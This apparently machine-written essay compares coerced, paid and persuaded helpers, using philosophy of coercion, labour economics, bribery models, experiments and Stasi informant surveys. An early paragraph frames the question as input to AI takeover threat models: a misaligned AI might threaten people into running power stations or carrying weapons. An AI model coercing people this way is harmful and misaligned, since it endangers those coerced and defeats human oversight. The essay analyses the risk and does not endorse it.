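# How reliable coerced helpers are, compared with paid or persuaded ones

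## What a coerced helper is and how one can fail

A coerced helper is someone who does a task because they have been threatened with harm if they refuse. Armies, secret police, slaveholders and thieves have all used coerced helpers, and have had to wonder how far they could rely on fear to get the work done.

One night in February 2009, an armed gang broke into a house in County Kildare, Ireland, and took hostage a young Bank of Ireland employee's partner, her mother and a five-year-old boy. The gang then sent the employee to his branch in Dublin for cash. According to AXA XL's *Tiger Kidnappings* (2018), an insurer's account of the case, he showed colleagues pictures of the hostages at gunpoint, and they opened the vaults and let him load his car. He handed over the money at a railway station, and the gang let the family go. *Family held hostage as €7m stolen from BoI*, published by the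 Irish broadcaster RTÉ on the day of the robbery, puts the sum at up to €7 million, while the insurer puts it at €7.6 million. The RTÉ report also includes the justice minister's complaint that nobody contacted the police until the money had left the bank.

From the gang's point of view, he was a perfect helper. The harder question is how often people who help under threat run away, tell someone, spoil the work or do it badly, and whether they do so more often than people who help for money or because they believe in the task.

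The reliability of coerced helpers also matters to writers on AI takeover. A misaligned AI system is one that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Until robots can do the work, such a system may need people to run power stations, move goods or carry weapons, and it could pay, persuade, trick or threaten them. A plan that depends on threatened people is fragile if they often fail in ways that alert others, but if they mostly obey, there is one less reason to expect a takeover to fail.

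### Threatened, paid, persuaded, deceived

A paid helper does a task for money or another reward. A persuaded helper does it because they have come to think it is right or worthwhile. A deceived helper does it because they are mistaken about what the task is or whom it serves. For example, a clerk who copies a secret file may want a €5,000 payment, think the public ought to read the file, believe the request came from her own ministry, or fear a stranger who has compromising photographs of her. The person, group or system trying to get the file is the principal, and an officer who directs her on the principal's behalf is her handler.

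Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* separates physical coercion, which moves or confines a body, from volitional coercion, which arranges a person's situation so that they act to avoid a harm. Only volitional coercion produces help. It leaves the victim's judgement intact and relies on it. Conrad Brunk's *The Problem of Voluntariness and Coercion in the Negotiated Plea* (1979) points out that a gunman says "your money or your life" to a bank teller because he trusts her to reason. This makes her help less reliable, because she will use the same judgement to decide when it is safe to stop.

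### Nozick's baseline

Most modern discussion of the concept starts from a 1969 essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his conditions. Nozick wrote of keeping someone from an action, and for a helper that action is refusing, so the conditions become:

1. The principal aims to keep the person from refusing.
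2. The principal communicates a claim to the person.
3. The claim indicates that, if the person refuses, the principal will bring about something that makes refusing less attractive than helping.
4. The person finds the claim credible.
5. The person does not refuse.
6. Part of the person's reason is to make the threatened consequence less likely.

The fourth condition requires only that the target believe the threat. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) notes in its commentary on Nozick that a successful bluff coerces even when the bluffer cannot follow through. Brunk gives the example of William Heirens, who pleaded guilty to three murders after his own lawyer told him that he would probably face execution otherwise. The lawyer knew that the police had gathered the evidence illegally and that a conviction was unlikely.

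Because of the fifth condition, a failure rate calculated among coerced helpers leaves out people who refuse at the outset. On Nozick's account, which most philosophers follow here, a person who defies the threat has not been coerced, so those people never become coerced helpers.

The list leaves open how a threat differs from an offer. Any threat can be reworded as an offer. For example, a robber can offer to leave you unhurt in return for your wallet. Nozick's answer was to compare the proposal with a baseline, "the normal or natural or expected course of events". A passer-by who keeps her wallet normally comes to no harm, so the robber's proposal would make her worse off than the baseline, and it is a threat. A customer who declines a holiday package normally gets no holiday, so the salesman has made an offer.

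"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined an owner who beats his slave every day and who one day promises to skip the beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick's solution was to use the baseline the recipient prefers when the two conflict. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat. The philosopher Michael Gorr wanted the recipient's preferences to decide every case, even when the baselines agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this finds coercion almost everywhere. Workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing, yet an employer who threatens to sack shirkers seems to be engaged in ordinary commerce.

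Whether a prosecutor's offer of leniency is coercive depends on the baseline. Suppose a man faces a burglary charge, and the prosecutor will drop it if he pleads guilty to a lesser one or gathers evidence against his friends. Either choice leaves him worse off than he was before the charge, but better off than he would be at a trial where the prosecutor pursued the strongest possible case. Kenneth Kipnis, a critic of plea bargaining whom Brunk answers, thought the prosecutor little different from the gunman, because both make a person choose between a certain small loss and an uncertain large one. Brunk replies that the proper baseline is what the man would face in a fair system without bargaining, not his life before the charge, because the law entitles nobody to escape prosecution. If the prosecutor has inflated the charges, or if asking for a trial means extra months in a cell, the "leniency"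 only returns the man to where he should have stood, and the deal coerces him.

American courts define coercion differently. According to Bowers's *Plea bargaining's baselines* (2016), they hold that a charge resting on probable cause can never be coercive, because the prosecutor has the legal right to bring it. When a man named Hayes refused to plead guilty to passing a forged cheque for $88.30, the prosecutor obtained a new indictment under a habitual-criminal statute with a mandatory life sentence. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Brunk counts this as coercive pressure, arguing that neither Hayes's record nor his offence warranted the life charge.

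The dispute extends beyond guilty pleas to informants. UNODC, the United Nations' drugs and crime office, writes that most informants are criminals who cooperate in exchange for a reduced charge, a lighter sentence or immunity. Much of the evidence on "coerced" informants therefore concerns people whom one scholar would call threatened and another would call paid.

When judging reliability, we can mostly set aside the lawyers' question of whether the threat was legitimate. A frightened man probably behaves in much the same way whether or not the threat is legal. His reliability should depend instead on his outside option, meaning what he can expect if he refuses or leaves, and on whether the principal has made it worse. This suggests counting a person as coerced if refusing would leave them worse off than if the principal had no hold over them. By this rule, a slave is coerced. So is a suspect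 whom police overcharge in order to recruit him, but a suspect whose charge would have stood in any case is closer to a paid helper whose wage is a shorter sentence. The rule also covers an example from the philosopher David Zimmerman, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, in which an employer offers a destitute islander work at a pittance after making sure that nobody can build a boat. The wage is better than starving, but the worker is coerced because the employer has removed the means of leaving.

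Even a good rule leaves some mixed cases. *Ethics of Human Intelligence Operations* (Petkus, 2010) examines the traditional list of motives for spying, which are money, ideology, compromise (or coercion) and ego, and finds that they seldom occur alone. Sexual entrapment, for example, may rely purely on the threat of exposure, or it may also involve persuasion and reward. Elyesa Bazna, the British ambassador's valet in Ankara during the Second World War, sold documents to Germany under the code name Cicero, mainly for money and partly because he disliked the British. His German handler deceived him by paying him in forged British notes, but Bazna believed he was being paid, and his work was excellent throughout.

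### Four failures

A helper can fail the principal by leaving, informing, sabotage or underperformance. Leaving covers escaping, deserting and stopping work. Informing is telling the police, an employer or an opponent about the coercion or the task. It includes the covert warning, in which the helper seems to obey but secretly signals that they are acting under threat. Sabotage is deliberately spoiling the task while appearing to do it, and underperformance is doing it with less effort, care or initiative than the helper could give.

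Adding these failures into one figure for unreliability would mean very little, because the damage differs so much in kind. A principal with 100 helpers loses half of one per cent of the output if one of them works at half speed, but may lose everything if one goes to the police. If each helper independently has a one per cent chance of informing, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. With ten helpers it is still nearly 10 per cent. Independence is a strong assumption, since people under the same threat watch one another and may all keep quiet, or all inform, together. Even so, a rate of informing that looks negligible can ruin a secret scheme, while a rate of slacking many times higher may only make it more expensive.

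Preventing one kind of failure can also leave more room for others. A worker who has escaped cannot spoil any more machines, and a fence that stops escapes keeps in the people who most wanted to leave. A low escape rate may therefore accompany many other failures or none, so each kind has to be measured separately. Some kinds are also harder to detect than others. A guard can count who is missing at roll call. Successful sabotage looks like an accident, and a nervous overseer may mistake accidents for sabotage. Underperformance is a matter of degree, and measuring it requires some idea of what the same person would have done willingly.

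Some failures are hard to place under a single heading. Dervan et al. (2023) argue in *Victims of Coercive Plea Bargaining* that coercive bargaining often yields false testimony, in which innocent people condemn themselves or others. A witness who lies to mislead the prosecutor commits sabotage, while one who says whatever will make the pressure stop is underperforming and may not know which parts of the story are wrong. The principal who acts on the testimony cannot tell the two apart.

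### One night or many months

The bank employee had to do one thing, which he already knew how to do, within a few hours, while the gang held his family. Nearly everything favoured obedience, since the danger was immediate, he had no time to plan, and the gang could see at once whether he had brought the money. But with an informant who must report every fortnight for three years, or a prisoner who must work a lathe, the principal has to maintain the threat, and the helper has time to learn its weaknesses.

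Failures also accumulate over time. If 5% of helpers fail at a single task, 95 in 100 succeed, but if 5% of those remaining fail each month, only 54 in 100 are still in place after a year. Raw failure percentages for a robbery and a labour camp are therefore not comparable, and a figure for long service should state the period it covers. The monthly rate could fall as the boldest people leave early and the rest settle into routine, or rise when the principal seems likely to lose.

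Nozick's conditions for coercion concern one particular act, and he asked what follows when there are several ways to carry it out. If P coerces Q into doing A, and Q can do A only by way of B or C, has P coerced Q into B? He left the puzzle aside. Choosing how to do a task gives a coerced helper room to sabotage it or put in little effort. That room is small when the task is opening a bank vault and much larger over a year of skilled work, where no threat can specify everything a conscientious worker would do unasked.

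### What the evidence leaves out

The cases are not a fair sample of people under threat because many victims never report, which creates selection bias. AXA XL says that people in the bank employee's position rarely risk alerting the police. This is plausible, but the insurer sells cover against such crimes and gives no count. Employers can keep quiet too. The Irish Examiner's *Bank agreed to open safe after employee’s family were held hostage* describes another Dublin raid, in which the bank accepted the gang's demand not to notify the police. Records of informants are even sparser. The NCJA's *Confidential informants get little protection from police* relays an Associated Press report in which the Harvard law professor Alexandra Natapoff says that police often make deals with informants "under the table", without documents.

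Cases in which people obey a threat tend to go unreported, which makes coercion look less reliable than it is. Suppose 100 people are threatened, and 20 go to the police while 80 obey. If all 20 police cases but only 20 of the other 80 become known, half of the 40 recorded cases are failures, when the true rate is one in five. Failures can also go unrecorded, which biases the record the other way. This happens when a clerk ignores a blackmailer and never hears from him again, or when a labourer quietly works at two-thirds of his strength.

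The surviving accounts are also biased. People whom the principal killed for resisting left few memoirs. Those who lived often had to explain themselves afterwards to courts and neighbours, and since coercion usually lessens blame, as Kiener observes, they had reason to stress both the threat and their own small acts of defiance. Principals' files sometimes overstate a helper's reliability, as when a handler wants credit for a productive agent, and sometimes understate it, as when a manager blames sabotage for a missed quota. Testimony is sometimes itself coerced. Petkus recounts the case of Mohammed al-Attar, an Egyptian Canadian whom a Cairo court convicted in 2007 of spying for Israel. He had confessed to recruiting other agents, but later withdrew the confession and said that Egyptian officials had tortured it out of him.

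The lack of a comparison group is, I think-free of any doubt, the worst of the three.

Principals do not choose at random whom to threaten and whom to pay. They threaten people who would not do the job for money or who are already in their power, and they tend to give them tasks that a guard can watch. A camp inmate who digs badly may be starving, unskilled or unwilling, and comparing him with a volunteer in an office doesn't show which. A fair test would compare the failures of threatened and willing people doing the same work, in the same place, under the same supervision. Few principals have kept such records, and those who did were recording output and escapes for their own purposes, usually without noting how many people they had held.

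## The economics of threats and wages

Economists have mostly studied coerced helpers in fields, mines and mills, where employers want effort from unwilling workers. They have worked out fairly precisely when threats get more out of workers than wages do, but they have studied much less how often workers run away, reveal secrets or break things.

### How a threat replaces a wage

*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) begins with an employer and a worker whose outside option, the payoff she could get elsewhere, is u. Before she answers his offer, the employer spends money on "guns", a term that also covers guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favor him. If she refuses, he hurts her by an amount g before she gets away, so refusing is worth u − g to her instead of u.

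If the worker accepts, she chooses her effort a, which is the probability that the job succeeds. The employer can see whether the job succeeds but not how hard she tries, so he offers a wage w for success and a punishment p for failure. He cannot fine her because she has no money.

Suppose that effort costs her a², that u is 0.25, and that the employer wants an effort of 0.5. She will work harder until the next bit of effort costs as much as it gains her. It costs 2a, and it gains her w + p, because success brings the wage and also spares her the punishment. An effort of 0.5 therefore requires w + p = 1. She also has to expect at least as much from accepting as from refusing:

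0.5w − 0.5p − 0.25 ≥ 0.25 − g

The employer gives her no more than he has to, so the two sides are equal. Solving both equations gives w = 1 − g and p = g.

| Coercion (g) | Value of refusing (u − g) | Wage for success | Punishment for failure | Average wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | −0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The worker puts in the same effort in every row. In the first row she is an ordinary paid helper. In the last she is unpaid, and the employer punishes her half the time even though she works as hard as he wants, because he cannot tell bad luck from slacking.

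In the middle row she is paid and also works under threat, which seems to be common. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite the International Labour Organization's finding that coerced labourers often earn close to what comparable free workers do, so being paid is poor evidence that someone isn't coerced.

In this model, coercion is g, the worsening of the outside option, and not the punishment p. Acemoglu (2020), in the lecture slides *14.773 Political Economy of Institutions and Development*, stresses this because an earlier model treated the punishment as the coercion. That model, in Chwe (1990), *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, showed that an employer can rationally threaten pain, and that the pain falls on people with bad alternatives. Chwe used it to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat child labourers and not adults, which makes sense if children had fewer alternatives. But Chwe's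 employer cannot change the worker's outside option. She gets at least what she could have had elsewhere, and accepts a job that includes whipping because her alternatives are as bad. Since the employer has not worsened those alternatives, she is a paid helper on very bad terms.

### Why threats and effort go together

Each extra unit of coercion, *g*, lets the employer cut the success wage by one unit. He pays that wage only when the job succeeds, so the extra unit saves him *a* on average, and he buys coercion until the next unit costs *a*. If *g* units cost *g*²/2, an employer who wants an effort of 0.5 chooses *g* = 0.5. If they cost half as much, he chooses *g* = 1 and stops paying wages.

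In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a worker who tries harder succeeds more often, so the employer has to pay her more often and threats save him more money. Most of their results follow from this, including that cheaper coercion leads to more effort, which would explain why some historians have found slave labour productive.

Employers use less coercion when workers have better outside options. A worker with good prospects is expensive to reward for each success, so her employer asks for less effort. Less effort produces fewer successes to reward, so threats save him less in wages. It also follows that a coerced worker is better off with an unproductive employer, since a productive one gains more from threatening her.

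Coercion is still inefficient. Moving from the first row of the table to the second leaves the worker 0.5 worse off and saves the employer only 0.25 in wages, before counting what he spends on guns. Coercion can even raise effort so far that the extra output isn't worth the strain of producing it.

These results depend on the employer being able to judge the work by its outcome. This is easier with a cotton harvest than with a set of accounts, where errors may surface years later.

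### Work that needs care

Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, divided tasks into effort-intensive ones, which mainly need exertion, and care-intensive ones, which mainly need attention. Pain works tolerably well for hauling but badly for careful work, where masters do better with rewards. He reasoned partly that strong emotion raises arousal, and he cited research in which anger improved physical but not mental performance.

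Fenoaltea found the pattern in mines. At Potosí, the silver-mining centre of colonial South America, forced workers carried and ground the ore, while the skilled pick-men at the seam face were all free. Slaves in the gold workings of the Colombian Chocó gained their freedom unusually often. He thought this fitted too, because they were recovering gold from surface deposits, which takes more care than strength. According to *Slavery and information* (2011), Roman masters also relied heavily on rewards, often offering slaves better living conditions, or the chance to win or buy freedom, in place of beatings.

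A resentful worker can also damage the property she works with, and some jobs give her much more to damage. Fenoaltea estimated that an American slave in 1860 worked with about $200 of animals, tools, buildings and other property open to malicious damage, a quarter of the price of an average slave. A Roman vineyard owner had more to fear from an angry slave than an American cotton planter did. The vines and other improvements were worth roughly the price of an ordinary slave for each slave on the land, even when that count includes four dependants for every worker.

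Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain the same pattern differently. In their model, an employer has more reason to threaten a worker as she becomes more valuable to him, so she avoids learning skills that are useful only to him and prefers those that improve her prospects elsewhere. She even has some incentive to sabotage his equipment, since that makes her less worth coercing. Coercion is therefore less viable in jobs that depend on skills workers must learn for one particular employer.

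The two explanations make different predictions when a principal threatens somebody who already has the skill. If a gang forces a trained accountant to launder money, it doesn't need to get her to invest in learning her trade, because she did that years ago. But if Fenoaltea is right, she should still do the work worse than she would for a fee.

Some of the evidence on how pressure affects performance comes from studies of pay. *Agency and Anxiety* describes experiments that Ariely and colleagues ran in rural India, where they could afford to offer very large rewards. Participants could earn about a month's average consumption by succeeding in a single task. In all six tasks, performance either fell as the reward grew or rose at first and then fell. Ariely and colleagues suggested that many participants had collapsed under the pressure, though nobody had threatened them. High stakes may spoil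 careful work whether they come from threats or rewards, in which case a desperate paid helper could be as clumsy as a frightened one.

### Obeying or reporting

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, the worker can run away but never does, because the employer always offers just enough to keep her. In another version, she can leave after the job has succeeded or failed, and the employer adjusts the terms so that she stays. She can sabotage the work only by making herself less productive before the employer decides how many guns to buy, and he sees the result. She cannot sabotage in secret or inform the police or a rival, so the model mainly covers underperformance.

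Until 1875, British law let employers prosecute workers who quit in breach of contract. Such prosecutions were extremely common, and each one involved a worker who had left despite the threat of prosecution. Acemoglu's slides report a study by Naidu and Yuchtman, who found that employers prosecuted more when demand for labour was high. This supports the prediction that employers use more coercion when labour is worth more to them.

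A rough way to bring informing back in is to compare the cost of obeying with the cost of reporting. The condition that follows is this reference's own illustration and not a published result. Let L be the threatened loss and k the cost of doing what the principal wants. Let v be the chance that the harm comes even if the helper obeys, and s the chance that reporting ends the threat. Obeying costs k + vL on average and reporting costs (1 − s)L, so a threatened person complies when

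k + vL < (1 − s)L

If L = 100, k = 20 and v = 0.1, the helper's expected loss from obeying is 30, and she complies as long as s is below 0.7. If v rises to 0.5, her expected loss is 70, and she complies only if s is below 0.3. A helper who thinks the principal will probably hurt her even if she obeys needs much less faith in the police to go to them.

The severity of the threat has a limited effect. Dividing both sides by L turns the condition into s < 1 − v − k/L, so a larger L only reduces the cost of the task relative to the threat. With v at 0.1, a threat ten times as bad raises the cut-off for s from 0.7 to 0.88. The cut-off can't exceed 1 − v, here 0.9, so if the police are more likely than that to end the danger, she should report however severe the threat is.

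Repeated demands can also make refusal the better choice. Someone who expects five demands, and loses 20 by meeting each one, would lose 100 by complying, plus the expected 10 from the chance of being harmed anyway. That total of 110 is more than the 100 she would lose if she refused and the threat were carried out, so she does better to refuse even if reporting is hopeless. People who expect each demand to be the last may still keep complying well after they should have stopped.

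The condition leaves out a lot. The helper acts on her own estimates of v and s, which she makes in fear and usually with little information, so they may be far from the true odds. She may refuse on principle, or obey because the harm would fall on her child, whose safety she won't risk at any odds. She may also be able to give a covert warning, which has some of the benefit of reporting at less risk.

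### Silver or lead

Principals often offer a bribe and a threat together. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, named their model after the choice that Colombian drug cartels put to judges and officials, silver or lead. A pressure group wants a favour from an official who earns a wage w. Doing the favour costs the official c, which might be guilt or the risk of getting caught. The group offers a bribe b and threatens a punishment p. The official gives in if

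w + b − c ≥ w − p

which reduces to b ≥ c − p. If the favour costs the official 100 and the threat is worth 60, a bribe of 40 is enough. Threats make bribes cheaper, so groups that could not have afforded to corrupt anyone now can, and corruption becomes more frequent.

The group pays a bribe when an official gives in, but has to carry out a threat only when the official does not. Some officials cannot give in, perhaps because someone is watching them or because they are incorruptible, and the group has to punish them. If almost everybody gives in, threats cost the group almost nothing. Officials end up with w − p, their wage minus the harm from the punishment, whether they give in or not. Able people expect this and choose other careers, so the quality of officials falls.

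Dal Bó and colleagues also report a rare case in which the number of people threatened is known. In June 2002 the FARC, a Colombian guerrilla movement, demanded that 463 of the country's 1,098 mayors resign, and threatened them with kidnapping and assassination. Two months later it had killed two mayors, and 222 of the 463 (48%) had resigned. León Valencia, a former guerrilla turned analyst, called this "a tremendously cheap and efficient tactic", but 52% of the threatened mayors were still in office. Some of those may have resigned later or quietly struck a bargain to stay, and some of the 222 may have had other reasons to go. Resigning is also about the easiest thing a principal could ask for, since it takes one letter and everyone can see whether the mayor has sent it.

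Colombian judicial workers seem to have reasoned similarly when they went on strike in 1989. They reportedly asked for bulletproof vests, armoured cars and metal detectors at court entrances rather than higher pay. In the basic model they were right, because the wage w appears on both sides of the official's condition and cancels out, so higher pay does not make an official harder to coerce.

Pay did matter in Italy, however. *Plata y Plomo* (Pulejo and Querubín, 2023) used a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cut-off, to study what happened when members of municipal cabinets earned more. Better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public procurement, and criminals attacked them significantly more often. This fits a later version of the Dal Bó model, in which corrupt officials who are caught lose their wages, so higher pay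 gives them more to lose by giving in. Violence may also be a poor sign of criminal control, since criminals attacked more where officials had stopped cooperating, and a town with no attacks may be one where everyone obeys.

### Threats in the laboratory

These models all treat the helper as somebody who weighs costs and benefits. Many people also cooperate out of goodwill, and a threat may destroy that. Fehr and Rockenbach tested this in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (2003), with anonymous pairs who played a game once for real money. An investor and a trustee each started with 10 units. The investor sent the trustee any part of the 10 and named the amount they wanted back. The experimenters tripled what the investor sent, and the trustee chose how much to return. Twenty-four pairs played this version. In another 45, the investor could also threaten a fine of 4 units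 if the trustee returned less than requested.

Thirty of those 45 investors threatened the fine, and their trustees returned 30.3% of the tripled money. Trustees returned 47.6% when the investor could have threatened a fine but chose not to, and 40.6% when no fine existed. Ten of the 30 threatened trustees returned nothing. Investors who threatened a fine finished with 9.2 units on average, less than they had started with, while those who held back finished with 13.8.

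Some of that gap comes from the kind of investor who threatens. Those who chose not to threaten a fine had also sent more, 8.7 units against 6.8, and people repay generosity. Fehr and Rockenbach controlled for the sums sent and requested and still found that the threat cut repayments by about 4.6 units, but these controls may not capture every difference between investors who chose to threaten and those who didn't. Comparing all 45 pairs with the game without fines avoids this problem. Trustees in those pairs returned about 8.2 units on average, against 7.8 in the game without fines, after receiving slightly more. The option to fine therefore made little difference overall, because the goodwill lost when investors used the threat was about equal to the goodwill gained when they declined to use it.

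Threatening a fine reduced repayments much more when investors asked for more than an equal split. Trustees facing these demands returned 22% when threatened and 60.1% when not. When the request was modest, they returned 35.2% with the threat and 43% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Fehr and Rockenbach concluded that people resent sanctions they see as unfair, and a coerced helper will nearly always see them that way.

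Fehr and Rockenbach then repeated the game with 50 new pairs and showed the investors how trustees had behaved the first time. Thirty-four of the 50 investors still threatened the fine, which the researchers attributed to a desire to punish cheats. This result means that the popularity of threats among principals is weak evidence that threats work.

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld found a similar reaction to control in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). Their agents held 120 points and chose how many to give to the principal, who received two points for each one. Before the agent chose, the principal could impose a small minimum or leave the choice open. Most agents gave less when the principal imposed the minimum, and most of those who did said that it felt like distrust.

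Both experiments measure how much people do beyond what anyone can force them to do, which is what a principal loses when a willing helper becomes resentful. They provide much less evidence about fear, because a trustee who defied the investor lost just 4 units of experimental money, worth little in cash. No ethics committee would approve an experiment with a threat like the one facing a Colombian mayor.

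## Informants recruited under pressure by the Stasi and by police

Manfred Hempel, an officer in the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, studied how well frightened informants worked. In a doctoral dissertation registered in 1967 at the Stasi's own law school in Potsdam, he sorted informants by their reasons for agreeing to help and compared those reasons with their handlers' ratings of their work. Most records of coerced help lack a comparison group, but his survey has one because the Stasi used frightened, self-interested and convinced people for broadly the same job.

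Stasi informants reported on neighbours, colleagues and friends. According to the archive's notes on Hempel, there were about 189,000 informants in 1989, or one for every 89 citizens, and about 620,000 over East Germany's existence. They typically served for six to ten years or longer, so their handlers needed them to keep working long after recruiting them.

### How the Stasi preferred to recruit

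Stasi recruiters looked first for volunteers and appealed to political convictions, according to the archive. They offered material rewards less often, and deliberate blackmail was rarer still. In the 1950s and 1960s, when most of the people in the survey joined, recruiters used coercion comparatively often, exploiting private emergencies, compromising material and fear.

The Stasi recognised three bases for recruiting someone: the candidate's convictions, his personal needs and interests, and his wish to make amends and protect himself. Recruitment using compromising information usually relied on the third. The officer had to write a proposal setting out the basis, the planned conversation and the candidate's possible reactions, and get his superiors' approval. The Stasi assumed that a candidate would weigh effort, benefit and risk, much as workers do in economists' models.

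The Stasi's rules told officers to make the candidate feel, as far as possible, that he was deciding freely and after careful thought. He usually signed a pledge and picked a code name, and he received his first task as part of the recruitment.

### The two questionnaires

Hempel first went through the Stasi's personal files but found too little in them about motives, so he used two written questionnaires. In one, handlers scored each informant from 0 to 7 on reliability, task fulfilment, secrecy, initiative and honesty. He counted 6 and 7 as good, 3 to 5 as average and 0 to 2 as poor. In the other, informants explained in their own words why they had agreed and whether they wanted to carry on.

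Judging by his percentages, the sample was about 445 informants. In the smallest groups, one person makes up 1.9 or 2 per cent, which gives the group's size. Dividing that size by the group's share of the whole sample gives the total. The head counts below were calculated from the same percentages and may be off by one or two.

He sorted the informants' reasons into eight types, adapted from a psychologist's list of reasons why people learn. The table gives each type's share of the sample and the percentage of its informants whom handlers rated poor in the early phase of the work.

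| Motive for agreeing | Share of sample | Poor reliability | Poor task fulfilment | Poor secrecy | Poor initiative | Poor honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Enjoyment, such as the thrill of conspiring | 11.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| 2. Personal advantage | 27.4 | 7.4 | 14.9 | 1.6 | 24.8 | 5.8 |
| 3. Pressure and compulsion | 23.4 | 10.6 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 26.9 | 11.5 |
| 4. Ambition and fear of failure | 11.4 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 3.9 | 17.7 | 7.8 |
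| 5. Practical life goals | 36.9 | 9.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 | 25.9 | 9.3 |
| 6. Social identification | 11.2 | 12.0 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 18.0 | 12.0 |
| 7. Seeing the work as necessary for society | 60.5 | 5.5 | 8.8 | 1.8 | 18.3 | 4.8 |
| 8. Moral duty and conscience | 49.1 | 3.2 | 7.3 | 1.4 | 13.8 | 2.3 |

Hempel's "pressure and compulsion" type is closest to the coerced helper. He defined it as agreeing because fear or pressure makes agreement seem the only option, and considered "I have no choice, so I'll say yes" a typical thought. Social necessity and moral duty describe persuaded helpers. Personal advantage and practical life goals come nearest to paid helpers, although few of these people can have earned anything like a wage.

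### How the frightened recruits worked

Handlers rated informants recruited under pressure the worst of eight groups on task fulfilment, secrecy and initiative. These informants were about three times as likely as those who cited moral duty to be rated poor on reliability, and five times as likely to be rated poor on honesty. Only 18.3 per cent of them showed good initiative, and 21.2 per cent carried out their tasks well.

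The pressure group did not come last on every measure. Of the informants who had joined out of social identification, 12.0 per cent were rated poor on reliability, compared with 10.6 per cent of the pressure group. But only about 50 informants had joined for that reason, so the 12 per cent is six people, and one fewer would reverse the order. When Hempel looked at why informants were still working instead of why they had joined, social identification was associated with stable, good conduct and pressure was not.

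Informants recruited under pressure and those acting from self-interest were rated much more like each other than like those acting from conviction. Handlers rated 26.9 per cent of the pressure group poor on initiative, compared with 25.9 per cent of those with practical goals and 24.8 per cent of those seeking personal advantage. The pressure group was clearly worse on honesty, with 11.5 per cent rated poor against 5.8 per cent of the advantage seekers. The ratings suggest that a Stasi officer who used favours instead of threats would have got a somewhat more truthful informant who was about as passive.

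Most frightened recruits were still usable. Handlers rated about 89 per cent of the pressure group average or better on reliability and about 95 per cent on secrecy, which is the closest the survey comes to measuring informing. About five of the 104 people in the pressure group had poor secrecy, compared with about three of more than 200 in the duty group. Poor secrecy might mean anything from careless talk to telling a friend about the Stasi's approach.

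Hempel also asked the informants whether they had decided voluntarily to help. Among those who said no, handlers rated the early work of 10.4 per cent as poor and 4.1 per cent as good. Among those who said yes, they rated 4.2 per cent as poor and 13.7 per cent as good. The rest of both groups were rated middling. The involuntary group had about 48 members, so its 10.4 per cent is five people. If handlers had rated two of them middling instead, the figure would have been 6.3 per cent.

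The two groups differ much more in whether they wanted to continue. Among informants who called their decision voluntary, 76.0 per cent wanted to continue without reservation, 22.3 per cent wanted to continue only conditionally and 1.7 per cent wanted to stop. Among the others, the figures were 46.8, 46.8 and 6.4 per cent. The 29-point gap in unreserved willingness is very unlikely to be chance, even with so few people in the smaller group. Yet only about three of those who felt forced into informing said outright that they wanted to stop, and nearly half told the Stasi that they wanted to continue without reservation. They may have adapted to informing, or they may not have felt able to answer the secret police candidly.

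### Why blackmailed recruits said they had chosen freely

Hempel also split the answers about voluntariness by method of recruitment. Everyone whom the Stasi had recruited through material interest called the decision voluntary, as did 89.6 per cent of those recruited through political conviction and 76.0 per cent of those recruited with compromising material.

This is partly because officers had worked to produce that answer. They were supposed to let the candidate feel that he was choosing, and he then wrote out a pledge by hand. A recruiter who presents the arrangement as a chance to make amends gives the candidate a flattering account of his own behaviour, which he has good reason to adopt if he has to live with the decision for ten years.

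Hempel doubted that compromising material always makes people feel compelled. In his view, what mattered was the experience of pressure, whatever the facts of the case. A shop manager caught falsifying the accounts, for example, may feel mostly relief when an officer proposes cooperation instead of a trial. Conversely, some people took a simple request from the Stasi as a threat, although it had no compromising material on them. A typical thought, he reported, was that the Stasi must have its reasons for asking, so it was better to agree. This may be why 10.4 per cent of those recruited through conviction called their decision involuntary.

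People also seem to have used "voluntary" to mean that they had made a choice, which is true even of a coerced person. About 104 informants gave pressure as a main reason for agreeing, but only about 48 called the decision involuntary. Even if all 48 were in the pressure group, more than half of that group did not call it involuntary. Another of the typical thoughts shows how somebody could agree under pressure and still call the decision voluntary. The officer had called it voluntary, and the person agreed because it seemed better for him.

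The involuntary recruits are therefore the people who felt forced, while the "voluntary" recruits include many blackmail victims. Most of the 76 per cent count as coerced too, because the Stasi's hold over them made refusing worse. Some of them presumably worked badly, so counting them as "voluntary" narrows the gap between the groups.

The informants were also answering their own secret police, and frightened informants had the most reason to give the safe answer. Hempel thought their answers deserved a high degree of trust, though he admitted that secrecy made them very hard to check, for example by surveying the same people twice. Some informants did risk unwelcome answers, with about one in five calling their own cooperation partly or wholly dishonourable and only 52.0 per cent describing the Stasi's secret methods as honest. Still, the true share who felt forced is probably higher than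 the reported share.

### How far to trust the ratings

The handlers rated informants they ran themselves and, in many cases, had presumably recruited. If they scored generously to earn credit, every group looks better than it was, though this need not distort the comparison between groups. A handler's expectations could distort it, because he knows which informants he had to pressure and may expect them to be sly and lazy. Some of the dishonesty he reports could be only his suspicion.

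Handlers also rated the early phase in retrospect. Some informants had joined before 1956, so in the mid-1960s their handler was scoring work from a decade earlier, perhaps done for a different officer.

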